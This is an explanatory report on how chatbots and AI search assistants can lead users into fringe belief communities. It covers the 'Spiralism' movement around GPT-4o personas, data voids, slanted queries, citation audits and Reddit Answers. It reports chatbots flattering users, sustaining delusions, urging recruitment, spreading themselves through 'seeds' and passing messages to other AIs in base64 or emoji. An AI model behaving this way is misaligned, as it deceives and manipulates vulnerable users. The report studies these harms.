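The YouTube results offer only limited reassurance about assistants. Someone who subscribes to an extremist channel has shown that they want that channel, but someone who asks an assistant to find people in the same situation has shown only a wish for company, and the assistant may introduce them to the group's explanation for that situation. YouTube also typically displayed about twenty suggestions beside a video, most of which people ignored, while an assistant may name only one or two groups and give reasons for choosing them.

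Facebook's bans would also be difficult to copy. They removed groups from recommendations but mostly left them in search results, in line with Mark Zuckerberg's 2019 remark about dubious groups: "If people really seek it out on their own, fine." With an assistant, seeking out a group and receiving a recommendation can be the same act. Facebook hosted every group on its list and could inspect their posts, but it still couldn't keep the list accurate from one week to the next. An assistant that searches the open web has much less information about the groups it finds. If it can also join them for the user, misclassifying one would be harder to undo.

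## Spiralism: chatbots that sent their users to one another

In 2025, people who had been talking to chatbots, mostly to OpenAI's GPT-4o, began to post very similar mystical messages about "the Spiral", a symbol of self-awareness, growth and unity among AIs. Many said that their chatbot had woken up and written the post itself. Some founded subreddits, Discord servers and websites to spread these ideas, whereas Facebook had recommended groups that already existed.

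The software engineer Adele Lopez named the movement Spiralism in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. A Reddit thread had described such posts in July 2025, two months before her essay, according to *Part Two*, an episode of a podcast about chatbots as cult leaders.

Conversations could take this turn without the user looking for it. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, who used ChatGPT to work on screenplays. In spring 2025, during what she calls her regular writing, it told her that she had "created a way for me to communicate with you" and that she was 42,000 years old. She thought this was crazy, but the chatbot kept insisting, and "after a while it gets to feel real". It also promised to help her find her soulmate, and sent her to meet someone who did not exist. According to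 CBS News, she waited for him and he never showed up.

### From a private chat to a public project

Lopez describes a typical case in stages, which she labels by month from April to August 2025. The timing varied a lot, and she admits she chose the order partly for the sake of the story.

In the first stage, the awakening, a Reddit user reports that their chatbot has become self-aware. The chatbot now has a persona, a character that it keeps up from one message to the next. Some users had started with a "seed", a short text that someone else wrote to bring out such a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a newer model, and about half of them worked. But she says in *Parasitic AI* (2026), an update for the non-profit CivAI, that the personas usually appeared without a seed.

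The user then introduces the persona on several subreddits about AI sentience, typically with a few sentences of their own followed by a long manifesto from the chatbot. Users call the human and the persona a "dyad", and the two often sign their posts together. Posts about the AI gradually replace posts about the user's earlier interests. One post on r/artificial revealed partway through that the AI, "Nexis", had written it, not the user.

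In the next stage, users take on a project. Some publish seeds, or "spores", which describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it on another company's model. Others write manifestos, found a community, or campaign for AI rights, especially a right to memory, because the personas describe the reset between chats as a painful "Ache". In the essay, Lopez called the project "a very consistent development", but the CivAI update puts it at about 30% of cases. She considers this a high rate for something that takes so much work, and it probably is, but most users never got that far.

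In the last stage before recovery, users copied their chatbot's messages into Reddit threads and pasted the replies back so two personas could converse. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Many messages contained rows of emojis and alchemical symbols, supposedly for other AIs to read. Lopez asked several models to translate one of these, and their translations agreed only loosely. In another thread, the personas switched to base64, a standard encoding that looks like gibberish but is easy to decode. Lopez decoded the text and found rules against violence and a recruitment plan with a posting schedule for three platforms, job titles for recruits and a first task for each newcomer. She does not report whether anyone followed the plan.

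Users most often began to recover after a chatbot told them a lie too blatant to believe. One user had thought for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious when a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged ChatGPT's claims. When confronted with this, ChatGPT replied that it had been trying to please. Lopez suspects that this confession was also an attempt to please, and she may be right, since the user clearly wanted to hear it by then.

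### How Lopez found her cases

Lopez looked through what she describes as hundreds if not thousands of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. She worked by hand and avoided AI tools in case they sabotaged the work. She alone decided what counted as a case, and no second reader checked her decisions.

Lopez's method works well for describing what people posted, but it can't show how common such conversations are, because she couldn't find the ones people kept private. It is also unclear how much of the similarity between the personas comes from the way she searched. She calls alchemical triangles "a good tell" for this kind of persona, and searching for triangles would select accounts that share them.

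She lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. But she had no comparison group, and must have relied largely on what users chose to disclose. People who post about mysticism on Reddit may mention drugs more often than other people, whether or not they use a chatbot.

The link to GPT-4o is stronger, though popularity explains some of it. Lopez attributes the vast majority of cases to that model, and elsewhere uses an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries. It would therefore have started most of the cases even if every ChatGPT model had been equally likely to start one. In almost all the cases she found, the user had been using ChatGPT, although one man appears to have used only DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

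Lopez found a few cases from January 2025 onward and a sudden rise at the start of April. She mainly suspects an OpenAI update of 27 March, but her only evidence is that the dates fit. Another update, which OpenAI withdrew in April because it was too flattering, came out too late to have started the rise, though many people blamed it. The memory feature of 10 April, which let ChatGPT draw on past chats, also came slightly too late, unless OpenAI had been testing it on many users beforehand. Users often blame this feature, and one woman told CBS News that "a huge amount of us" began to spiral because of it.

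### Did the chatbots ask users to recruit?

These conversations could have produced a movement in three ways. The chatbot could have urged its user to publish, users could have found one another through their shared vocabulary, or their posts could have influenced later models. The evidence for each is quite different.

Chatbots urged some users to spread the word. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), a summary of a report The Verge published that August, says chatbots told some users that they had a special role and should pass the ideas on to other people and even to other chatbots. AInauten (2026), which summarises the same report, describes a post that ended by urging readers to spread the knowledge through books, scientific papers, videos and music. Lopez adds that when users moved a persona to another company's model, the chatbot had often suggested the move.

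It is much less clear how often the idea came from the chatbot. Lopez found few full transcripts, and a Reddit post does not show what the user typed beforehand. She concedes that users often wanted to bring out this behaviour and show it off. Someone who asks a chatbot what it would say to the world is more or less asking for a manifesto. But Lopez thinks most users who took on projects were not the sort of people who would otherwise have done so.

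Long conversations seem to make such messages more likely. TechRepublic cites research by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which found that emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from their usual assistant persona. Coding and writing tasks moved them far less, so Small's experience may have been unusual. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study that modelled how people and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs. People introduced delusional ideas in short bursts. Chatbots kept those ideas going, mainly by staying consistent with their own earlier messages, so a chatbot that had once called itself awake could go on saying so for weeks.

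All of this could happen without a chatbot having a plan. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that some personas deliberately spread themselves, and points to the reaction when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025. Users campaigned for its return, and an OpenAI employee noticed that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages he received. The company brought it back within days. But people who had been writing everything with GPT-4o would naturally have used it to write their complaints too.

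In most of these accounts, the chatbot encouraged users to address the public rather than directing them to a particular group. An assistant can therefore help create a belief community without searching for one, and a rule that applied only to recommendations of existing groups would not cover this.

### A shared vocabulary

The best-documented mechanism is users finding one another. Rolling Stone (2025) describes people who called themselves "Flamekeeper", "Mirrorwalker" or "Echo architect" after long conversations with chatbots. One of them, a frequent poster named David, wrote on his Reddit profile that readers who felt it were "already part of it". The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone's finding that users were connecting with others who had similar visions, and that many were collaborating on Reddit and Discord to spread them.

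Newcomers to the gangstalking forums who had a vague fear could pick up a vocabulary from other members, whereas many Spiralists got theirs from a chatbot, in private, and then discovered that strangers used the same words. This may show only that many people were talking to the same model, but someone who believes that a hidden intelligence is making contact could see it as independent confirmation. Some users were instead upset because they thought someone had copied or leaked their insights. Lopez treats their annoyance as evidence that the themes had arisen separately in most conversations. This seems reasonable, since people who know they borrowed an idea rarely accuse others of stealing it.

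The vocabulary also makes the groups easy to find. Few people outside the movement write about "Flamebearers", a title that personas often gave their users, so a search for the word in mid-2025 would probably have returned mostly the movement's own writing. A user could have learned the term from one assistant and asked another what it meant. No study seems to have examined how often this happened.

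Moderators of ordinary subreddits tried to keep these posts out. In June 2025, 404 Media reported that the moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit for people who want AI to advance faster, had quietly banned more than 100 users who thought they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. Not all of these users would have been Spiralists.

The bans may have led users to subreddits where fewer people would argue with them. Lopez writes that other subreddits also shut such posts down quickly, and that this often prompted users to found their own. A user quoted by CivAI described being "bullied bad" on r/ChatGPT and now talking almost only to AI. That is one person's account, but it fits the worry from the Reddit research that rejection elsewhere makes fringe groups more attractive. Moderators might avoid some of this by sending a civil private message when they remove a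 post.

### Posts written for future models

Some Spiralists wrote mainly for AI models. According to Lopez, an explicit purpose of many manifestos was to get Spiralism into the training data of the next generation of models. Whether this worked is conjecture.

There is good reason to doubt that chatbots from different companies behave alike because they learned from Spiralist posts. Lopez induced Spiralism-like behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the movement existed. Anthropic had also found that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards gratitude, mysticism and spiral emojis. There is plenty of older human writing on these themes, and models could apparently pick them up from it. A new model that talks about spirals may have learned to do so from Spiralist posts or from the same sources as Gemma.

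A developer could test this by training two copies of a small model, one with Spiralist posts and one without, and comparing them in long conversations. Lopez recommends leaving the posts out in any case. This would take little effort, but too broad a filter could also remove criticism of the movement and accounts by people who left it.

Search could have an effect much sooner than training, because an assistant with web access can read a post soon after it appears and repeat its claims to someone who asks whether their chatbot is awake. This is plausible but also untested. Seeds demonstrably pass the behaviour from one user's chatbot to another's, at least some of the time. They need neither search nor training, but a person has to paste them in.

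### Objections to the parasite comparison

Lopez calls a persona's relationship with its user parasitic when it harms the user, and thinks most cases qualify, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs. She stresses that a parasite need not intend anything. She says that psychosis was the exception, that many cases seemed benign, and that outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

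A commenter on the essay objected that it said very little about what the users believed. If they thought that a sentient being was in trouble and that posting its words would help, the commenter argued, their behaviour would be misguided altruism and easy to understand. The commenter imagined a description of Christianity as an unusual kind of text that infects people and gets them to build large halls, with no mention that Christians believe it is true. The commenter also pointed out that parasites don't usually have voluntary hosts.

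Another reader defended the approach, saying that one could study how the claim that AIs deserve rights spreads without settling whether it is true, since it could spread well either way. The first reader replied that ideas spread because people choose to pass them on, and that explaining those choices requires looking at what people believe.

Lopez answered that consent was irrelevant, since an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of importance. She had tried to write that most cases were harmless but couldn't honestly do so.

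The first reader's argument is stronger. The comparison with a parasite describes the harm but does little to help a friend or an assistant decide what to say, whereas knowing the user's reasons helps them decide where to begin. Someone who is afraid of abandoning a suffering being needs a different conversation from someone who enjoys being the Flamebearer. Lopez recognises this in her advice, and she runs an archive to which people can send their persona if they want to leave it but feel guilty.

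The word "deluded" also doesn't fit many of these users well. Lopez found that they were humbler than typical cranks and often added a disclaimer that they knew little about the subject. Someone who thinks a chatbot might be conscious, but would change their mind if given a good reason, has at most an unusual belief. Other users were plainly ill. One apologised for all their earlier posts and said that the AI had been "inducing psychosis in me". Some people who have come out of such episodes now meet in the Human Line Project's support group.

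### How large the movement is now

Lopez estimates that the number of cases reached roughly 10,000 at some point in 2025, across Reddit, Discord and three other platforms, though TechRepublic calls the number uncertain. If it is roughly right, there was about one case for every 19,000 daily ChatGPT users, based on the figure of 190 million that Lopez used. Cases also can't be counted as members, because a person could post manifestos for months without joining any group.

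Brinsa, citing The Verge, says that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, and that some seemed to be preaching more to future training data than to people. The volume of posts therefore makes the movement look larger and more sociable than it was.

It has since shrunk, but it is unclear by how much. Posts dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's summary of The Verge. In March, Lopez wrote that about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about the Spiral since the previous August. Five months later, The Verge reported that about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active and devoted to it. Her original group therefore seems to have changed little over those months, even as the total number of posts fell. Applying the same proportion to the figure of 10,000 would give 5,000, but this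 assumes that the accounts she tracked are typical, which nobody has shown, and leaves out anyone who started later.

*Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) says in its headline that the belief is gaining more and more followers. The article opens with the same estimate of 10,000 cases in 2025, which can't show growth in 2026. Much of the press coverage that August relied on Lopez's research, so the number of articles is weak evidence of the number of believers.

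Newer models can still behave similarly under some conditions. In May 2026 OpenAI began to give ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-relevant context so that it could recognise risks that build up gradually. This might help a user who becomes frightened or suicidal over several weeks, but it could easily miss one who is sleeping well, feels very happy and asks for help setting up a Discord server.

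## What search assistants find, and how the question shapes it

Search assistants can choose only among the pages their queries return, and those queries start from the user's wording. Two people with the same worry can therefore get different answers, and meet different people, because only one of them has learned a community's terms. This problem arises with many subjects, and a search for Spiralist jargon such as "Flamebearer" is an extreme case.

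### One worry in three wordings

Suppose a user hears voices at night and suspects that someone is causing them. The table lists three ways to ask about this and the pages that would probably rank higher for each. These are predictions based on how search works, not test results.

| What the user types | Pages likely to match | What the wording assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I block V2K at night?" | Forums and videos by targeted individuals, sellers of shielding, a few critical articles | Somebody is transmitting the voices |
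| "I keep hearing people talk about me through the wall at night" | Advice on noisy neighbours, threads by people in thin-walled flats, some mental health pages | Very little |
| "What causes auditory hallucinations at night?" | Health services, hospitals, medical reference sites | Nobody is really speaking |

A hospital's page on hearing voices might help someone who asks about V2K ("voice to skull"), but it is unlikely to contain the abbreviation. Searching in medical terms should bring up the most reliable pages, but these are the terms a convinced believer is least likely to use, and they would misdirect someone whose neighbours really do shout. A plain description of what the person hears leaves both possibilities open, so it is the best starting point for an assistant that can't tell which is true.

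Assistants rewrite questions before they search, so they could turn the first wording into the second. Many match pages by meaning as well as by exact words, which should help a question about V2K reach pages about voices. But rewriting can also introduce jargon the user never typed.

Researchers could check these predictions with methods they already use on other subjects. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) used three versions of each of 157 yes-or-no questions about baby care and pregnancy. "Can infants have juice?", for example, was also reworded to ask whether juice was safe and whether it was unsafe. For *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast cancer misinformation on TikTok, researchers gave a language model 1,155 post titles from the subreddit r/breastcancer as examples of how people there talk, and had it write searches in six framings.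 Researchers could do the same with post titles from a gangstalking forum.

### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Most rare terms do no harm, because nobody searches for them and nobody has a reason to write misleading pages about them. The danger comes when someone publishes material about such a term for ideological, political or commercial reasons and then gives people the term to search for.

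Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes what first caught the two researchers' attention. People were building up material around new terms and seemed to be creating "an ecology around the terms", without trying to send everyone to a single website or become famous for inventing the word. The pages about V2K fit this description, except that most of their writers are probably reporting what they think is happening to them and aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Someone who searches for the term gets much the same results whether or not the writers intended to manipulate people.

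Data voids can also fill with better material. Journalists and researchers have written about gangstalking for more than a decade, so an assistant that searches for the word today should find some critical pages. It would probably find fewer for the forums' more specialised terms, such as "directed conversation".

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that data voids affect what people believe. In five experiments, Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, and the researchers encouraged some of them to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false or misleading articles, even though media literacy courses often recommend it.

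In the first experiment, searching raised the chance that someone rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, or about 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% switched to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true switched to false. The third experiment used the same articles three to six months after publication, by which time fact-checkers might have checked them, and the effect was almost as large. The effect was similar in a fourth experiment, run in June 2020 with articles about COVID-19.

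In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the results Google showed people. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall. The rise was concentrated among people whose results included a lot of unreliable news. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. This comparison can't prove that the unreliable results caused the rise, because the researchers did not randomly assign people's results. People who write careless queries might also be easier to convince.

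The wording of a search made a large difference to its results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap came from searches returning the original article, but excluding it, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One of the articles warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches for that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it did. This is only one article, but the extra word seems to have worked much as "V2K" would, by leading to the few people who used it.

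In most of the experiments, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, particularly those from little-known outlets. They may have taken any second mention of a story as confirmation, and second mentions are easy to find on a forum where members repeat one another's explanations.

Other studies have found that searching helps. In *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?*, online search reduced false beliefs connected with South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, the Korean minority in Japan. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support for it, but their feelings about Koreans got worse. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching. The findings may differ because reliable sources had already answered some claims but not others. If so, "look it up"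 is good advice for a well-known falsehood but not for a term that only believers use.

### People search for what they already believe

Searches can also mislead when many reliable pages cover the subject. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, and many of the studies were about uncontroversial topics such as caffeine.

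Researchers asked 768 people what they believed about six subjects and what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way. They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had been trying to confirm a belief, so most people seem to slant their searches without meaning to.

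The researchers assigned search terms at random. Some people googled "Nuclear energy is good" and others "Nuclear energy is bad", and afterwards the first group viewed nuclear energy more favourably. The same pattern appeared for all six topics. In a follow-up on caffeine, people received different search terms but, unknown to them, identical results, and the difference disappeared, so the effect came from the results rather than the search terms themselves. The effect extended to behaviour. Among Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

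ChatGPT's replies had a similar effect. They mentioned the other side near the end, but this evidently doesn't cancel out a slanted question. The gap between the two groups was much smaller with ChatGPT than with Google for nuclear energy (0.50 standard deviations against 1.39) but larger for crime rates (0.53 against 0.29).

Leung and Urminsky also tried several remedies. Letting people run a second search of their choice did not help, although only 130 people took part in that study. Asking people beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs cut the gap by about half. Changing the results worked better. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half received a direct answer, and half received an answer of similar length that covered several perspectives. The second group ended up with a more positive view of ageing and found the answer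 just as useful and relevant. The study did not measure whether that view was more accurate.

This remedy would need changes to help with an unusual belief. Leung and Urminsky expect it to work only when people's beliefs can still change, so it may do little for someone with a delusion and more for a newcomer who is unsure. Listing arguments for and against V2K would also create false balance, and the search for them would probably stay inside the data void. An assistant could instead drop the jargon and search more broadly for reasons why people hear voices at night. Microsoft's Bing assistant did something similar in 2023, but only sometimes, turning "gas prices will go up" into a search for "gas prices prediction". People's questions about caffeine still slanted the beliefs they formed.

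### Asking in a conversation

People put more of their opinions into questions they type to a chatbot than into queries they type into a conventional search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and then write a short essay. Forty people used a conventional search engine, 38 used a chatbot based on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each subject, all three systems drew on the same 47 articles, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral.

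The researchers counted the queries that favoured each person's existing view, subtracted those that went against it, and divided by the total. The average was about 1% for the search engine, 15% for the chatbot without links and 16% for the chatbot with them. Since people made only three or four queries each, the difference between the search engine and either chatbot was roughly half a query per person in one short session. One person complained to the chatbot that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking the question.

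Neither system noticeably changed people's stated attitudes, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when people then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users more strongly favoured the one they agreed with. Their ratings of the two articles differed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users.

The query counts may make conventional search look more balanced than it was. Its users asked fairly neutral questions but then opened more articles that agreed with them (4.5 on average) than articles that did not (3.3). Chatbot users have no list of articles to choose from, so some of the same bias may have appeared in their questions instead.

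In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 73 new participants a chatbot that agreed with them and another 75 a chatbot that opposed them. Each chatbot was instructed to favor its side and retrieved only neutral articles and articles supporting that side. The comparison group was the 75 people who had used a neutral chatbot in the first experiment.

| What the researchers measured | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
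|---|---|---|---|
| How far queries leaned towards the person's own view | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| How far the essay leaned towards it | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| How much more the person agreed with the article on their own side, in points | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the slant of people's questions. The opposing one barely affected their questions, and its effect on how they rated the articles was too small to distinguish from chance. But it seemed to make their essays more balanced, perhaps because they had to write with the material it gave them. People noticed when a chatbot opposed their views, but those with an agreeing chatbot did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral group rated theirs. Because the neutral group came from the earlier experiment, comparisons with it are weaker than those between the two new groups.

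A sycophantic assistant would resemble the experiment's agreeing chatbot, and its user might not notice anything wrong. Someone who asks a slanted question about being followed could get a sympathetic answer, ask a more slanted question next, and be using the community's vocabulary within a few turns. This extrapolates from the experiment, whose participants had ordinary political opinions and spent about 20 minutes on the task.

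All of these experiments used older technology. Aslett's last experiment dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Sharma and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Leung and Urminsky used ChatGPT-3.5 and an early version of Bing's assistant. Current assistants are much more capable and may ask a clarifying question or notice that a query is slanted. But they can also run more searches for the user, and people still tend to ask slanted questions.

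There appear to be no direct replications on 2026 models. The nearest follow-up is *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on finding live events. Chat users searched fewer of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) and more often asked for events that were not in the catalogue. The paper attributes this to another kind of echo chamber, in which people ask for what they expect to find and the system returns matching results. The result suggests that chat can narrow a search even when people have no political opinion to defend, though searching for events is very different from searching for material about a delusion.

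### What assistants cite

The wording of a question limits which pages an assistant can find, but the assistant still has to choose among them. In the largest audit of these choices, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users between March and May 2025. The models rarely cited news outlets with low credibility. But only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and the credibility ratings Yang used do not cover forums, so the finding is little evidence about the pages a targeted individual would want.

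Yang also looked at 1,534 cases in which users had compared two answers and chosen the one they preferred. The quality of the news sources made no significant difference to their choice. A developer that relied on users' ratings might therefore not notice if an assistant's sources got worse.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions from real people about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the citations to the 25 most-cited websites, a third went to government sites and 8.8% to social media, including Reddit and YouTube. But those 25 sites accounted for less than a quarter of all citations. The rest were spread over thousands of other sites, and 59% of all the sites in the audit appeared only once. An assistant answering a question about V2K would probably draw on obscure sites like these, so we can learn very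 little about its likely sources from the totals.

About 16% of the sources whose text the researchers could collect appeared to be AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the detection software missed nearly a third of the articles in a test on websites known for publishing AI-written text. Almost all the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most popular sites. So an assistant could cite a Spiralist manifesto as one person's testimony when another chatbot wrote it.

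Forums probably appear more often when a question asks about experience. They were rare in the mental health audit by Nguyen and colleagues, whose questions were mostly about clinical facts. By contrast, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found in March 2026 that Google's AI search and xAI's Grok both cited Reddit more often than any other website. A quarter of the questions in that audit asked for experiences and opinions, and another quarter for product recommendations. A request to find other people with the same problem would probably bring up forums too.

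Results for one assistant also don't necessarily apply to another. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five systems, found that they differed sharply in the sources they cited and the wording of their answers, and that biases in their choice of sources grew as they wrote.

### Ordinary posts can enter an answer within days

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found that ordinary users could post on an average of eight of the ten websites that each of ten AI search platforms cited most often. In April 2026 the researchers tested whether their own posts would appear in AI search answers. They invented a concept and a product, and took a position on a subject that people were already discussing. They published an article about each on nine sites, including distinctive phrases or numbers so that they could recognise their material later.

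Within a week, eight of the ten platforms had cited the articles about the invented concept. Only three had cited those about the invented product, and three those about the opinion. After a platform first cited the articles about the concept, 63% of its answers on the subject cited them and 32% repeated a planted detail. For the opinion, the figures were 19% and 3.5%. The existing discussion seems to have diluted the new posts.

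The researchers had in effect created a data void by inventing the concept, then filled it themselves. Believers who coin a term for their experience do the same, usually without intending to influence anybody. A few sincere posts about a new kind of transmitter could become the main source for anyone who asks about it the following week.

People can also pay a company to do this. The researchers paid one $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and it published 13 posts on five sites. One AI platform cited them within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed, but someone who sells Morgellons cures could afford the price. Where the posts appeared mattered more than their number. The researchers put 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and these went uncited for a week.

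Health services and charities could use the same route. A clear page about what people mean by V2K, on a site that assistants often cite, would have little competition from other reliable pages. It would need to use the community's term prominently, and an organisation might worry that doing so would lend the term credibility. When people already search for a term, the benefit probably outweighs that risk.

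### Why the citations are not the whole story

The links under an answer can leave out a page where the assistant found a term or an explanation, and can include pages that contributed very little. On the platforms that cited the invented product, 36% of answers linked to the researchers' articles, but fewer than 5% repeated anything distinctive from them.

Assistants answer some questions without searching. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 8.8% of answers had no citations, rising to 11.6% for health questions. *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a paper from a firm that studies how brands appear in AI answers, found visible search queries for 18 of 23 commercial questions to ChatGPT but only two of 55 informational ones. The sample was small, and the firm had assembled it for its own purposes. Still, a user who asks what V2K means might get an answer that comes entirely from the model's training,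 with no links to check.

An assistant answering the person who hears voices at night might read a forum thread, adopt its description of "attacks" that get worse after dark, and cite only a hospital and a charity. The links would look reliable, and an auditor who counted them would record no use of forums. To detect the forum's influence, researchers need either the assistant's log of the pages it opened or planted phrases like those in the Fudan University experiments on invented topics.

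### Reddit Answers

In October 2025 the moderators of r/FamilyMedicine, a medical subreddit, discovered that Reddit's own AI tool was treating forum posts as advice. The tool, Reddit Answers, draws on what people have posted on the site to answer questions. According to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*, someone reading the subreddit in Reddit's app noticed that the app had added links to "Related Answers". One of these, on managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, a plant extract that the US Food and Drug Administration says can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

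Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes a healthcare worker's complaint about Reddit Answers. The first post the tool cited urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom. The healthcare worker also asked about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services, but another led to a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* adds that the tool gave both sound and potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborns.

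The kratom answer is more worrying than the heroin one, although heroin made the headlines. The heroin post came up after someone asked about heroin, but Reddit placed the kratom suggestion beneath a thread where nobody had asked for it. Readers could easily have assumed that the doctors on r/FamilyMedicine approved of it.

Reddit had built the tool into the site and given the moderators no setting to control it, so they could not switch it off. They could remove a member's dangerous comment but not an answer the tool displayed beside the discussion, and they had no way to flag a bad answer. Several asked Reddit to let medical and mental health subreddits opt out.

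In response, Reddit stopped showing Related Answers on sensitive topics next to people's posts. A spokesperson said that the tool already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities, along with some mature topics. The company did not say that it would stop using individual posts that told people to abandon their medication, and it did not announce an opt-out for moderators. On 18 October, r/FamilyMedicine still had a notice at the top of its page urging members to disregard all of the tool's answers.

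The heroin post may well have been an honest account of one person's experience. On the forum, readers could see who wrote it, how others voted and whether anyone objected. Much of that context is lost when a tool turns the post into an answer. Similarly, an assistant might summarise the first post in a gangstalking thread and omit a former believer's reply with counter-evidence.

### What forum posts can add

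An assistant could avoid these problems by ignoring forums, and many specialists would probably approve. Yang cites a study in which 21 expert users of AI search generally distrusted answers that relied on forums, blogs and opinion pieces. But official pages leave out much that people need to know. A hospital's website can explain that hearing voices has many causes and that treatment often helps, but it is unlikely to describe how someone told their sister about the voices, what the first week on a new drug felt like, or what a support group is like for someone too nervous to speak.

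Forum posts can also be ahead of official advice, as they were with long COVID. People who use illegal drugs warn one another online about contaminated supplies and explain how to respond to an overdose, and a filter that removed every post about drugs would remove those warnings too. Even for kratom, researchers who studied online posts found that much of the discussion was about how to quit. A tool that reflected the whole discussion, instead of one enthusiastic post, might have given r/FamilyMedicine readers a useful warning.

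First-hand accounts may be especially valuable to someone who is beginning to doubt an unusual belief. Only a former believer can describe what it was like to hold the belief and then stop, which readers won't learn from a psychiatrist's page explaining that it is false. Several members of the Human Line Project started to recover after recognising themselves in another person's story. These stories are often on the same sites as the posts an assistant would try to avoid, so blocking whole sites would remove the stories too.

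It therefore makes more sense to judge what a post is evidence of than to accept or reject forums altogether. A post is good evidence of what its author felt or tried, but poor evidence of what caused the problem or whether a remedy would work for anyone else. In answering the question about V2K, an assistant could use medical sources for the possible causes of night-time voices, then quote someone who had once blamed a transmitter and say that this was one person's account.

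## Personal agents that remember, search and act for the user

A search assistant looks into V2K when a user asks about it, but a personal agent can return to the subject days later without being asked, because it remembers earlier conversations, works while the user is away and can use the user's accounts. OpenAI and Meta launched agents like this in September 2026.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI calls its agents Dots. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, works towards the user's goals around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, by text message, or in the workplace programs Slack and Teams. The longer someone works with a dot, the more it learns about their preferences and way of thinking. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that only Pro subscribers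 could use Dots at first, but OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers on 2 December. Dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot detects that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. OpenAI had already tried a simpler version in a feature called Pulse. According to the company's description, quoted by Platformer, ChatGPT did research without being asked, based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps, and presented the results as cards.

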